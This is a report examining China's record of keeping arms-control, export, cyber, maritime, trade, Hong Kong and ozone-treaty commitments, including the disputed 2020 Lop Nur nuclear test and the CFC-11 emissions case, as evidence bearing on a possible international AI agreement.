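| Commitment | Status | How outsiders check it | Main allegation, and who makes it | Public evidence | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Binding | Inspectors visit civil reactors that China volunteers; nobody routinely inspects its exports | Help for Pakistan's weapons programme (US government) | Declassified intelligence; a sale of centrifuge parts in the mid-1990s | Its cooperation with Pakistan is peaceful |
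| Pledge not to help nuclear plants outside international safeguards, 1996 | Political | Foreign intelligence | A Chinese company contributed to such work in Pakistan (US Commerce Department, 2025) | A trade-restriction notice | It investigates and punishes illegal exports |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, 2004 | Political | Scrutiny by other members | Later reactors at Chashma in Pakistan break the guidelines (US government) | Nobody disputes the construction, only whether the rules allow it | The deal predates its membership |
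| Missile-export pledges, 1992 to 2000 | Political | Foreign intelligence | Missile goods for Pakistan, Iran and others (US government) | Intelligence findings and sanctions | It enforces its own export controls |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1984 | Binding | Annual declarations, no inspections | An undeclared past programme and suspicious toxin research (U.S. Department of State) | Unpublished intelligence; gaps in the declarations | It never had such a programme |
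| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Binding | Declarations and on-site inspections | Interest in drugs and toxins with weapons uses (U.S. Department of State) | Little in public | It complies fully |
| Nuclear testing moratorium and test-ban treaty, 1996 | Moratorium political; treaty signed but not in force | Worldwide sensors; no inspections yet | A secret test on 22 June 2020 (US government) | A weak seismic signal | The charge is groundless |

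### Nuclear and missile exports

China made many of its most alarming nuclear exports before it had promised not to. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that China had been exporting nuclear materials since 1981 without International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, the accounting and inspections that keep civil material out of weapons. The motive was mostly money. In late 1979 China's State Council had told its ministries to start selling surpluses. During the next two decades China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, cooperated with Iran on nuclear technology, and sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

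The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their nuclear weapons, but forbids them to help anyone else make them. China is one of the five, but it joined only in 1992, so its earlier help to Pakistan broke no treaty. It was already a member in the mid-1990s, when a subsidiary of its state nuclear corporation sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, for use in a laboratory without safeguards. American officials concluded they could not show that China's leaders had approved the sale. In May 1996 China pledged to give no more help to nuclear facilities without safeguards.

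According to the US government, China then sharply reduced its nuclear transfers. Congress had made this a condition of American nuclear trade with China. The two governments had agreed on that trade in 1985, but it did not begin until President Clinton certified the improvement in January 1998. China gave up income and some influence over a close partner, and in return got access to American reactor technology. American intelligence agencies were also watching for further sales. This reduction is the clearest case in the record of China changing its conduct to satisfy an agreement.

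China's reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan, are the subject of a dispute about how to interpret the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. The guidelines rule out building reactors in a country that keeps some nuclear facilities outside safeguards, as Pakistan does. China has built or is building five reactors at Chashma. It signed the contracts for two of them before it joined the group in 2004, and the United States accepts only those two. China has done this work openly, so other governments could object without having to uncover it first.

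China's record on missile promises is worse. In 1992 it agreed to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporters with no provisions for checking compliance. In 1994 it promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and in 2000 it promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Each promise was part of a bargain over American sanctions. American intelligence concluded that China had meanwhile delivered M-11 missiles to Pakistan. China argued that the M-11's range fell below the limit in the guidelines, while the United States replied that the missile could fly further with a lighter warhead. The 1994 text settled that dispute by applying the limit to a missile's inherent capability, which suggests that at least some of the trouble came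 from a poorly defined limit.

According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, official American reports indicate that the Chinese government has stopped taking a direct part in nuclear-related transfers and transfers of complete missile systems. The reports now accuse companies and individuals in China instead. In 2022 American officials raised a number of missile cases with Beijing, and most remained unresolved a year later. The briefing lists eight rounds of American sanctions or trade restrictions between June 2023 and May 2025, over goods such as propellant ingredients for Iran and equipment for testing large rocket motors in Pakistan. In April 2026 the State Department identified entities in China as Iran's main source for a range of ballistic missile equipment.

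In a passage of its 2025 white paper that China Daily printed, the Chinese government says it promptly investigates violations of its export controls. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, told Politico in 2017 that China had never given the problem enough priority or resources. When that goes on for twenty years, he said, "over time it becomes a choice". He has a point, but sanctions notices are accusations by one government, and they seldom show whether officials in Beijing approved a sale, ignored it or missed it. In any of these cases, McGuire's description is fair on missiles, because China promised a result and has not delivered it. AI developers are companies too, so this part of the record is highly relevant to an AI agreement.

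### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect. The U.S. Department of State assesses that China had an offensive biological programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that it reportedly turned anthrax, plague, ricin and several other agents into weapons. China joined the convention in 1984, so if those dates are right, the programme breached it for some years, though the department doesn't draw that conclusion. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever eliminated the programme, and it dates known production, at sites in Beijing and Lingbao, to before 1972.

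China has filed the convention's declarations every year since 1989, unlike many members, but has never mentioned either site or any offensive work. The American government also worries about current research by Chinese military medical institutions, including work on marine toxins that the declarations leave out. The convention allows research for protective or peaceful purposes, so the same toxin can be legal or illegal depending on why a laboratory keeps it, which outsiders can rarely establish from published papers. Inspections might help, but the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol in 2001. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, adds that allegations that China transferred biological items to Iran led to American sanctions.

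Inspectors visit chemical plants in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention. When China joined in 1997, it declared former weapons production facilities, which it had never publicly acknowledged. China may have been more open about its chemical past than its biological past because inspectors were coming, or the American account of the biological programme may be wrong. The remaining American worry is about drugs that could incapacitate people. The United States raised China's interest in these drugs, and in toxins, at a meeting of the convention's members in November 2024.

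US intelligence about Chinese chemical exports has been wrong before. In 1993 US officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and after weeks of dispute inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. Much of the case against China on exports and biological weapons rests on intelligence that nobody outside government has seen, so outsiders cannot check it as they could the *Yinhe* claim.

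### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reported that he also said the Chinese military had hidden its testing because it knew the tests broke China's commitments, and that it was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. If he is right, China accepted a limit, exceeded it and hid the breach, as the sceptics expect it to do under an AI agreement.

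China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 listed countries ratify it, and nine have not. Under general treaty law, a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force. China has also declared a moratorium on testing, which is a political commitment. There is some disagreement about what counts as a test. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that the negotiators all understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, point out that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that it is technically hard to distinguish a permitted experiment from a tiny explosion.

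Earlier American statements were more cautious. According to Liang, the State Department said in 2019 that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not call them a violation. In 2020 the department said only that it could not rule out activities inconsistent with the moratorium. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* lists signs that worried officials at the time, including heavy excavation and the use of explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur, China's test site in the western desert. The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* notes that no annual compliance report has listed a test in June 2020. American analysts may have reinterpreted old data in light of new knowledge, or a different administration may have chosen to say more about the same evidence.

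#### The seismic record

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details of the alleged test on 17 February. A monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Six days later in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*). He added that the signal did not resemble a typical mining blast, in which miners set off many charges in quick succession.

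On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO, the international organisation that runs the treaty's sensors, said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. It confirmed on 17 February that its network had picked up two very small events at 9:18, twelve seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the organisation could not say with confidence what caused them.

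The organisation's coordinates put the two events roughly 60 kilometres apart, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts both more than 100 kilometres from the former test site. Locations for such weak signals are imprecise, so the distances don't rule out a test. The pairing doesn't show whether there was a test either. *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, an article from the journal *Science* reposted by Law in Action, explains that two jolts close together can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it made, or just from earthquakes.

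Seismologists can often tell explosions from earthquakes by their waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction and makes mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, also makes strong shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, detected the signal independently and found strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, as in an explosion. But it cautioned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence".

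Bigger events are easier to identify. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared recordings from several distances of a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site. They found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past tests.

#### How large an explosion could hide behind the signal

Dando estimated that a magnitude of 2.75 would mean perhaps tens of tons of TNT. The American officials say that China concealed the true size by "decoupling", which means setting off the device inside a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. Multiplying the apparent yield by a decoupling factor gives an estimate of the real yield. Liang cites a 2012 study by the American National Academies of Sciences that puts the factor at up to 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in harder rock. An explosion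 that appears to be 10 tons could therefore have been 200 to 400 tons in harder rock, or up to 700 in salt.

The geology is disputed. Rodgers and Bermudez say that the site's position in a salt lake suits decoupling, whereas Liang says that China's past tests there were in granite and other kinds of rock. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, calculates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion this way would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. He also warns that in hard rock, radioactive gas could escape through cracks and reveal the test even if the seismic signal did not. The United States has not publicly presented any such radioactive traces.

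Kitov also compared the monitoring data from 21 to 23 June 2020 with the waveforms of past events nearby, to find small events that the standard method misses. He found thirty across a wide area around Lop Nur, twelve of them on 22 June. Most occurred at hours that suggested mining and other industry. He did not know the alleged time of the test and did not identify any of the events as the test. His results show how often people cause small tremors in the region. This matters because a seismic signal alone cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size.

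Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite pictures of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They consider this inconclusive, since China could have tested elsewhere on the very large site or left nothing visible on the surface. Satellite images show new construction at Lop Nur over several years, including at least one new tunnel. Tong Zhao told Brumfiel that he takes the American claim seriously partly because of this construction and partly because secret intelligence may support the claim. Yeaw declined to say whether any such intelligence does.

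#### Motives on both sides

China would benefit from a small nuclear test. It has far less test data than the United States, so its scientists would learn more from each new test. The National Academies judged that tests with yields below 100 tons of TNT can help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve more advanced ones. Rodgers and Bermudez also raise the possibility that a test could accidentally produce a larger yield than intended. In 1957, an American safety test that should have produced little or no nuclear yield exploded with the force of 500 tons of TNT.

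The Chinese government calls the accusation groundless and says the United States invented it as a pretext for its own tests. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis", though Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) finds it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. DiNanno mentioned the announcement just before he made the accusation. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to want evidence that others can examine, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

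China has not made that easier. Yeaw says that in past talks China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its Nevada test site. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a paper from the Polish research institute PISM, says the State Department complained in 2020 that China had blocked the test-ban organisation's access to data from Chinese sensors. Both complaints come from the American government, but they fit the habit of secrecy that Chinese strategists defend.

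So the public evidence doesn't establish that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear, or that it took place at the test site. The claim is plausible and shouldn't be dismissed, since there may be undisclosed intelligence to support it, but it shouldn't be counted as a proven breach. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but nobody can request one until the treaty enters into force, which both governments have helped delay by not ratifying it.

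### What a good record would prove

Even if China had kept every promise in the table, that might be weak evidence of how it would treat a more demanding one. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments tend to sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had inferred, from the fact that governments keep most of their treaties, that punishment for cheating mattered little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement leaves more to gain from cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

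Suppose a government keeps all its easy promises but only a fraction *d* of its demanding ones. If easy promises make up a share *s* of the total, its overall rate of compliance is

s + (1 − s)d.

If nine in ten of the Chinese government's promises were easy and it always kept those, but it had only a 20 per cent chance of keeping a demanding one, it would still comply 92 per cent of the time. That figure would be a badly misleading guide to whether it would keep a demanding promise such as a cap on AI training. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) offers some support for the premise that most arms-control promises are easy, noting that Cold War agreements rarely forced either superpower to change its planned nuclear forces much.

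Some of China's commitments required little of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised its arsenal, set no limit on its size, and let China choose which civil reactors to open to inspectors. The export pledges required more because China was already selling. The test ban also required more because, according to Wu, it froze China's warhead technology at a low level. China's record on these harder commitments is mixed. The state sharply reduced its own nuclear transfers, but company sales continued, and one test is disputed. This mixed record gives sceptics a stronger argument than the simple claim that China cheats.

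China has accepted very few limits on the numbers of its own weapons or troops. One exception is a 1997 treaty with Russia and three Central Asian states that caps forces near their borders. Agreements with India from 1993 and 1996 also restrict troop concentrations along the two countries' disputed frontier. India accuses China of breaking them by massing forces there in 2020, while China says that Indian soldiers crossed the line first. Neither agreement with India provided for independent inspectors who could check these claims.

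No numerical limit applies to China's nuclear forces, which are still growing. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports an American intelligence claim that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. China does have a legal duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament, as Yeaw argues (The Washington Times, 2026), but the duty also binds the United States and the treaty sets no deadline. The build-up is therefore hard to call a breach. China has refused three-way talks on nuclear limits since 2020, which fits its strategists' reluctance better than a plan to sign and cheat.

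### Russian breaches and American exits

The Soviet Union and Russia signed many more limits than China and broke several. Besides its secret biological programme, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The United States found in 2014 that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. *U.S. Reports on Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Kuramitsu, 2024) describes a more recent State Department finding that Russia violated the chemical convention by using riot-control agents as a weapon in Ukraine.

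Yet Russia also kept agreements during the same years. In 2020 the American government judged that Russia was fully complying with New START, which included on-site inspections and regular data exchanges. The Federation of American Scientists reasonably concluded that cheating on some agreements doesn't mean cheating on all of them, and noted that Russia had its own interest in limiting American forces. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine had badly damaged relations. No public finding against China is as serious as the worst ones against the Soviet Union and Russia. But China has been subject to fewer limits and inspections, so it has had fewer opportunities to commit violations and any violations were less likely to be caught.

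The United States has mostly left agreements instead of breaking them. It withdrew from the missile-defence treaty in 2002, the intermediate-range treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, in 2020. Each treaty allowed members to leave lawfully after giving notice. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, was a political commitment with no withdrawal clause. The United States abandoned it in 2018 and restored sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its side. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a violation, while the American government called it a withdrawal.

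China has not left any of the treaties in the table. Chinese officials often contrast this with other countries' withdrawals. The comparison is accurate, but China has had less reason to leave because it has no limits on its nuclear forces. A lawful exit can do as much damage as a breach to a partner that has planned around an agreement. The main protection is the notice period, which was six months for both the missile-defence and the intermediate-range treaties. Six months may be long enough to train a frontier model, though it is a short time for building a fleet of missiles.

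## China's record on cyber, maritime, trade and environmental promises

Outside arms control, foreigners can often measure what China does without sending inspectors or relying on secret intelligence. Customs officers record its purchases, commercial satellites photograph its runways, and instruments on Korean and Japanese islands can detect a banned gas drifting from mainland China. The evidence on hacking is weaker, but private companies publish counts of intrusions.

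### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, at the White House with President Xi, President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" (transcript, The American Presidency Project). The promise covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, so both governments could still spy on each other's officials and armed forces. Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* adds that the two sides agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and to review those answers in a dialogue twice a year. The commitment was political, and no independent body checked it. Obama threatened sanctions on hackers who continued (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft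 but remains wary*).

The best-known measurement came nine months later in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covered 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, these groups successfully broke into victims' networks remotely 262 times, and 182 of those intrusions affected American organisations. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its word.

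But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In February 2013 a report had traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese military unit, and in May 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking. Xi was also centralising the military's cyber units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye attributes the fall to all of these pressures and treats the pledge as one event in a longer shift. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly to avoid embarrassment. The count therefore doesn't isolate the pledge's effect, and Xi may already have decided to reduce the hacking before he promised to stop it.

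FireEye's figures also depend on what it detected on its customers' networks, so a group that learned to hide better would drop out of the count even if it kept stealing. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge, but an intrusion breaks the pledge only if it has a commercial purpose. One of the groups collected files about navigational software from an American technology company. Both an air force and a manufacturer could use navigation technology, and FireEye concedes that nobody can tell which purpose a theft served without knowing who used the data.

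In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said publicly that China was no longer keeping to the agreement. A month later the Department of Justice charged two Chinese men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems, to reach those firms' data. Prosecutors said the men worked with China's Ministry of State Security and were still hacking in 2018. The Chinese government denied the charges, and neither man has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. An American jury did convict Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same ministry, of conspiring to steal aviation secrets. His scheme relied mostly on recruiting company employees, so the case shows that the ministry stole trade secrets but is only indirect evidence that it broke a promise about hacking.

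If the charges are sound, China held back from cyber theft for two or three years and then resumed it. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war. The United States was already imposing tariffs for other reasons, so the threat of sanctions made around the 2015 summit may have lost some of its force. Theft may also never have fallen as far as the number of detected intrusions did.

### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

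At the same news conference Xi spoke about the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim. He said through an interpreter that Chinese construction there did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization". Neither government had put this intention into an agreement, and nobody defined militarisation. The Chinese foreign ministry had said that April that the new islands would serve defence needs as well as civilian ones.

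The later construction is visible in satellite images. By September 2015 China had piled sand onto seven reefs and laid a runway about three kilometres long on one, Fiery Cross. It built similar runways on Subi and Mischief reefs, with hangars for fighter aircraft. In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank, published images that appeared to show anti-aircraft guns on all seven reefs. The American broadcaster CNBC reported in May 2018, citing US intelligence, that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest.

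Chinese officials answer that the weapons are defensive and that American warships have militarised the area. The defence ministry compared the guns to a slingshot that a householder keeps ready for a swaggering stranger at the door. This is a strained reading of what Xi said, because most people who heard him would not have expected missile batteries. China did what he had said it did not intend to do. It is harder to say whether he deliberately misled Obama. He may have meant only that the islands would not be bases for attack, or he may have changed his mind after an American destroyer sailed close to Subi Reef that October. Photographs of the finished bases are equally consistent with all of these explanations. If Xi had promised to install no missiles, the same photographs would have shown whether China kept the promise.

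China has also rejected an international ruling on its maritime claims. The Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China ratified in 1996. In 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea. China refused to take part in the case and calls the ruling null and void, although the convention makes such rulings binding on both parties.

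### Trade rulings and the Phase One purchases

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it promised to lower tariffs, open parts of its economy to foreign companies and accept the WTO's procedure for settling disputes. Under this procedure, a panel hears the complaint, and a government that loses must change its policy or face WTO-authorised retaliation.

James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free trade, reviewed the completed complaints against China in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018). They found that China had taken some step towards opening its market in every case but one, which the complaining country had not pursued. In 2015 China abolished its export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets, after losing a case over them. In other cases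 it moved very slowly. The WTO ruled against China in 2012 for shutting out foreign card-payment companies, but American Express did not receive its licence to process payments inside China until 2020.

The remedies help explain the slowness. A government that loses a case owes nothing for the harm it did before the deadline to comply, so it can break a rule, argue the case for years, then comply and keep what it gained. A government can therefore have a good record of obeying rulings while often breaking the rules, which is roughly what the US Trade Representative's annual reports to Congress allege about China.

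The Phase One agreement of January 2020, which paused the trade war of President Trump's first term, contained a much more exact promise. China undertook to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have done at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington tracked the purchases in trade statistics. He published the final tally in *China bought none of the extra $200 billion of US exports in Trump's trade deal* (2022). The target for the two years came to about $502 billion, and China bought 58 per cent of it. The title follows from simple arithmetic. Two years at the 2017 level would have been

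$502 billion − $200 billion = $302 billion,

whereas China bought

0.58 × $502 billion ≈ $291 billion.

The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. Chinese tourists and students stopped travelling to the United States, which cut American exports of services, but China's total imports rose sharply in 2021. China met about 83 per cent of its target for farm products but only about 37 per cent for energy, where the target was far above anything it had bought before. Aircraft exports suffered because Boeing's best-selling model was grounded for much of the period after two fatal crashes. Bown also regarded the targets as unrealistic from the start, and both governments kept most of their tariffs, which discouraged the trade they had agreed to increase.

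The agreement said that market conditions could affect the timing of purchases and that the two sides would consult if an unforeseeable event delayed compliance. It also allowed either side to impose penalties. The Biden administration imposed none over the missing purchases, and the US government opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the deadline. China's failure to make the promised purchases is weak evidence of bad faith, because no Chinese government could have sent tourists abroad in 2020. It is stronger evidence that Chinese leaders will sign a target they have little prospect of meeting.

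### The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong

The Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984 is a binding treaty that set the terms on which Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997. China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy, independent courts, and freedoms of speech, press and assembly, all unchanged for fifty years. In June 2020, after a year of huge protests, China's national legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the territory's legislature. In 2021 it reduced the directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. Britain has declared China to be in a state of "ongoing non-compliance" with the treaty.

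The Chinese government replies that security was always its responsibility and that Britain has had no say in Hong Kong since 1997. In 2017, a foreign ministry spokesman had already called the treaty a historical document without practical significance. The reply is weak because the promised freedoms run until 2047. China did all this openly, so secret cheating was not the issue. The treaty provides no court or penalty. Britain offered many Hong Kong residents a route to citizenship, and the United States sanctioned some officials, but neither step led Beijing to reverse course on what its leaders saw as a matter of their own political control.

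### The banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of a group of gases that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers once used it to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty from 1987, phases out CFCs. China joined in 1991 and had to end CFC production by 2010, with money from a fund that richer countries pay into. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, calls China the fund's largest beneficiary. Governments report their own CFC production to the treaty's secretariat, and by 2010 they were reporting practically none.

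#### How air samples exposed the production

Sunlight breaks CFC-11 down slowly in the upper atmosphere, so once production stops, the amount in the air should fall at a rate that scientists can predict. If *B* is the total amount in the atmosphere, τ its average lifetime and Δ*B* the change over a year, then the year's emissions are

*E* = Δ*B* + *B*/τ.

In round numbers close to the real ones, the air holds 5 million tonnes of the gas, which has a lifetime of 50 years, so natural processes remove 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 20,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 80,000 tonnes. Some emissions are normal because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but they should decline as that stock runs down.

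In May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that CFC-11 levels were falling only about half as fast as before. They estimated the extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year since 2013, plus or minus 5,000, and thought East Asia was the most likely source. Measurements from their remote stations could show that someone was releasing the gas, but not exactly where.

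Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source of the emissions using two stations closer to it, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When polluted air reaches one of these stations, the reading jumps above the background level. Researchers use weather models to work out where that air had been over the previous days, and so how much a tonne released in any given place would have raised the reading. They then search for the map of emissions that best reproduces several years of jumps. The team repeated the calculation with different models to check that the result did not depend on any one of them.

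They found that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. The rise came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Production must have been larger than these emissions, because newly made foam traps much of the gas and releases it over many years.

Evidence from the ground supported this. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam companies and tested samples of their chemicals. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports evidence of CFC-11 use from eighteen companies in ten provinces. According to the report, the legal replacement for CFC-11 had become expensive because new building standards raised demand for insulation just as China began to phase the replacement out. A small foam maker could save money by quietly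 going back to CFC-11.

#### What Beijing did

In its first official response, at a treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation denounced the EIA's findings as "baseless accusations", though it praised the atmospheric science. It said it had followed up on nineteen companies, found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, and was still investigating or awaiting tests at the rest. Ten months later, after Rigby's team had published, a centre belonging to the environment ministry told China Daily that large-scale use was "impossible" (Hou, 2019, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*). The centre relied on an industry association's calculation that purchases of legal foaming agents matched the output of foam, but the atmospheric measurements contradicted it.

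The ministry was nevertheless acting. China's own account, the *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system*, which UNEP circulated in 2019, describes three hidden plants that China destroyed. One stood behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province and kept no production records. Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies but tested products at only 394. They found CFC-11 at ten and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan (roughly $200,000). In a second campaign in 2019, they sent samples from 37 companies for laboratory tests.

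The government also tightened control of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. It stationed supervisors at all 16 plants that make the chemical as a by-product and ordered the plants to install meters. Legal producers of a related gas offered informers up to 500,000 yuan. A court later fined one insulation company 700,000 yuan for using CFC-11, according to the trade publication Cooling Post.

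None of this accounts for the scale of the production. The treaty's technical experts estimated it at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, and the EIA's Clare Perry said in a statement quoted by Cooling Post that the three plants were too small to explain that much. Officials seized about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at those plants, about 0.1% of even the lower annual estimate. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports that the EIA thought inspectors were looking in the wrong place because the gas came from unregistered businesses. Either the authorities missed most of the producers or those producers shut down before the authorities reached them.

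#### The measured fall

The same stations that exposed the emissions recorded what happened next. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives revised estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Raised years (to 2018 for the world, to 2017 for eastern China) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
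| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

CFC-11 emissions from eastern China fell by about two thirds, to slightly below their original level. This accounted for 60 per cent (±30 percentage points) of the worldwide drop. Nobody has located the source of the remaining excess, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations. Foam made illegally with CFC-11 will keep leaking the gas, and the scientists estimate that products and buildings in eastern China hold about 75,000 tonnes more of it than they did before 2013. They still expect only limited damage to the ozone layer if emissions stay down.

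Exposure in 2018 probably caused much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but some producers may have stopped before the first public accusation, whether because of earlier environmental inspections or because the price advantage had shrunk. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another banned gas, CFC-12, alongside it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China began falling a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining during 2017 and 2018.

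#### Intent and enforcement

A treaty of this kind obliges a state to keep production within the treaty's limits, so secret factories put China in breach even if its leaders did not know about them. But judging China's reliability requires knowing whether Beijing organised the production, tolerated it or missed it. Beijing's role was unclear in the missile-export cases, but the CFC-11 evidence partly clarifies it here.

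The central government had little to gain, since the savings went to small foam companies while Beijing risked its reputation and its payments from the treaty's fund. The plants that officials found were small and hidden from the authorities as well as from foreigners. Yang explains that about fifty licensed companies make ozone-depleting chemicals in China under strict quotas, whereas foam making is spread over many small businesses that officials inspected less closely. The CFC-11 was mixed into ordinary-looking chemical blends, and inspectors had no portable equipment to detect it. Factory owners told the EIA that inspections were rare and evidence was easy to hide, according to Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*. China admitted at a treaty meeting in November 2018 that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". Hu Min, a consultant quoted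 in Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, also blamed poor enforcement of the law rather than indifference to the treaty.

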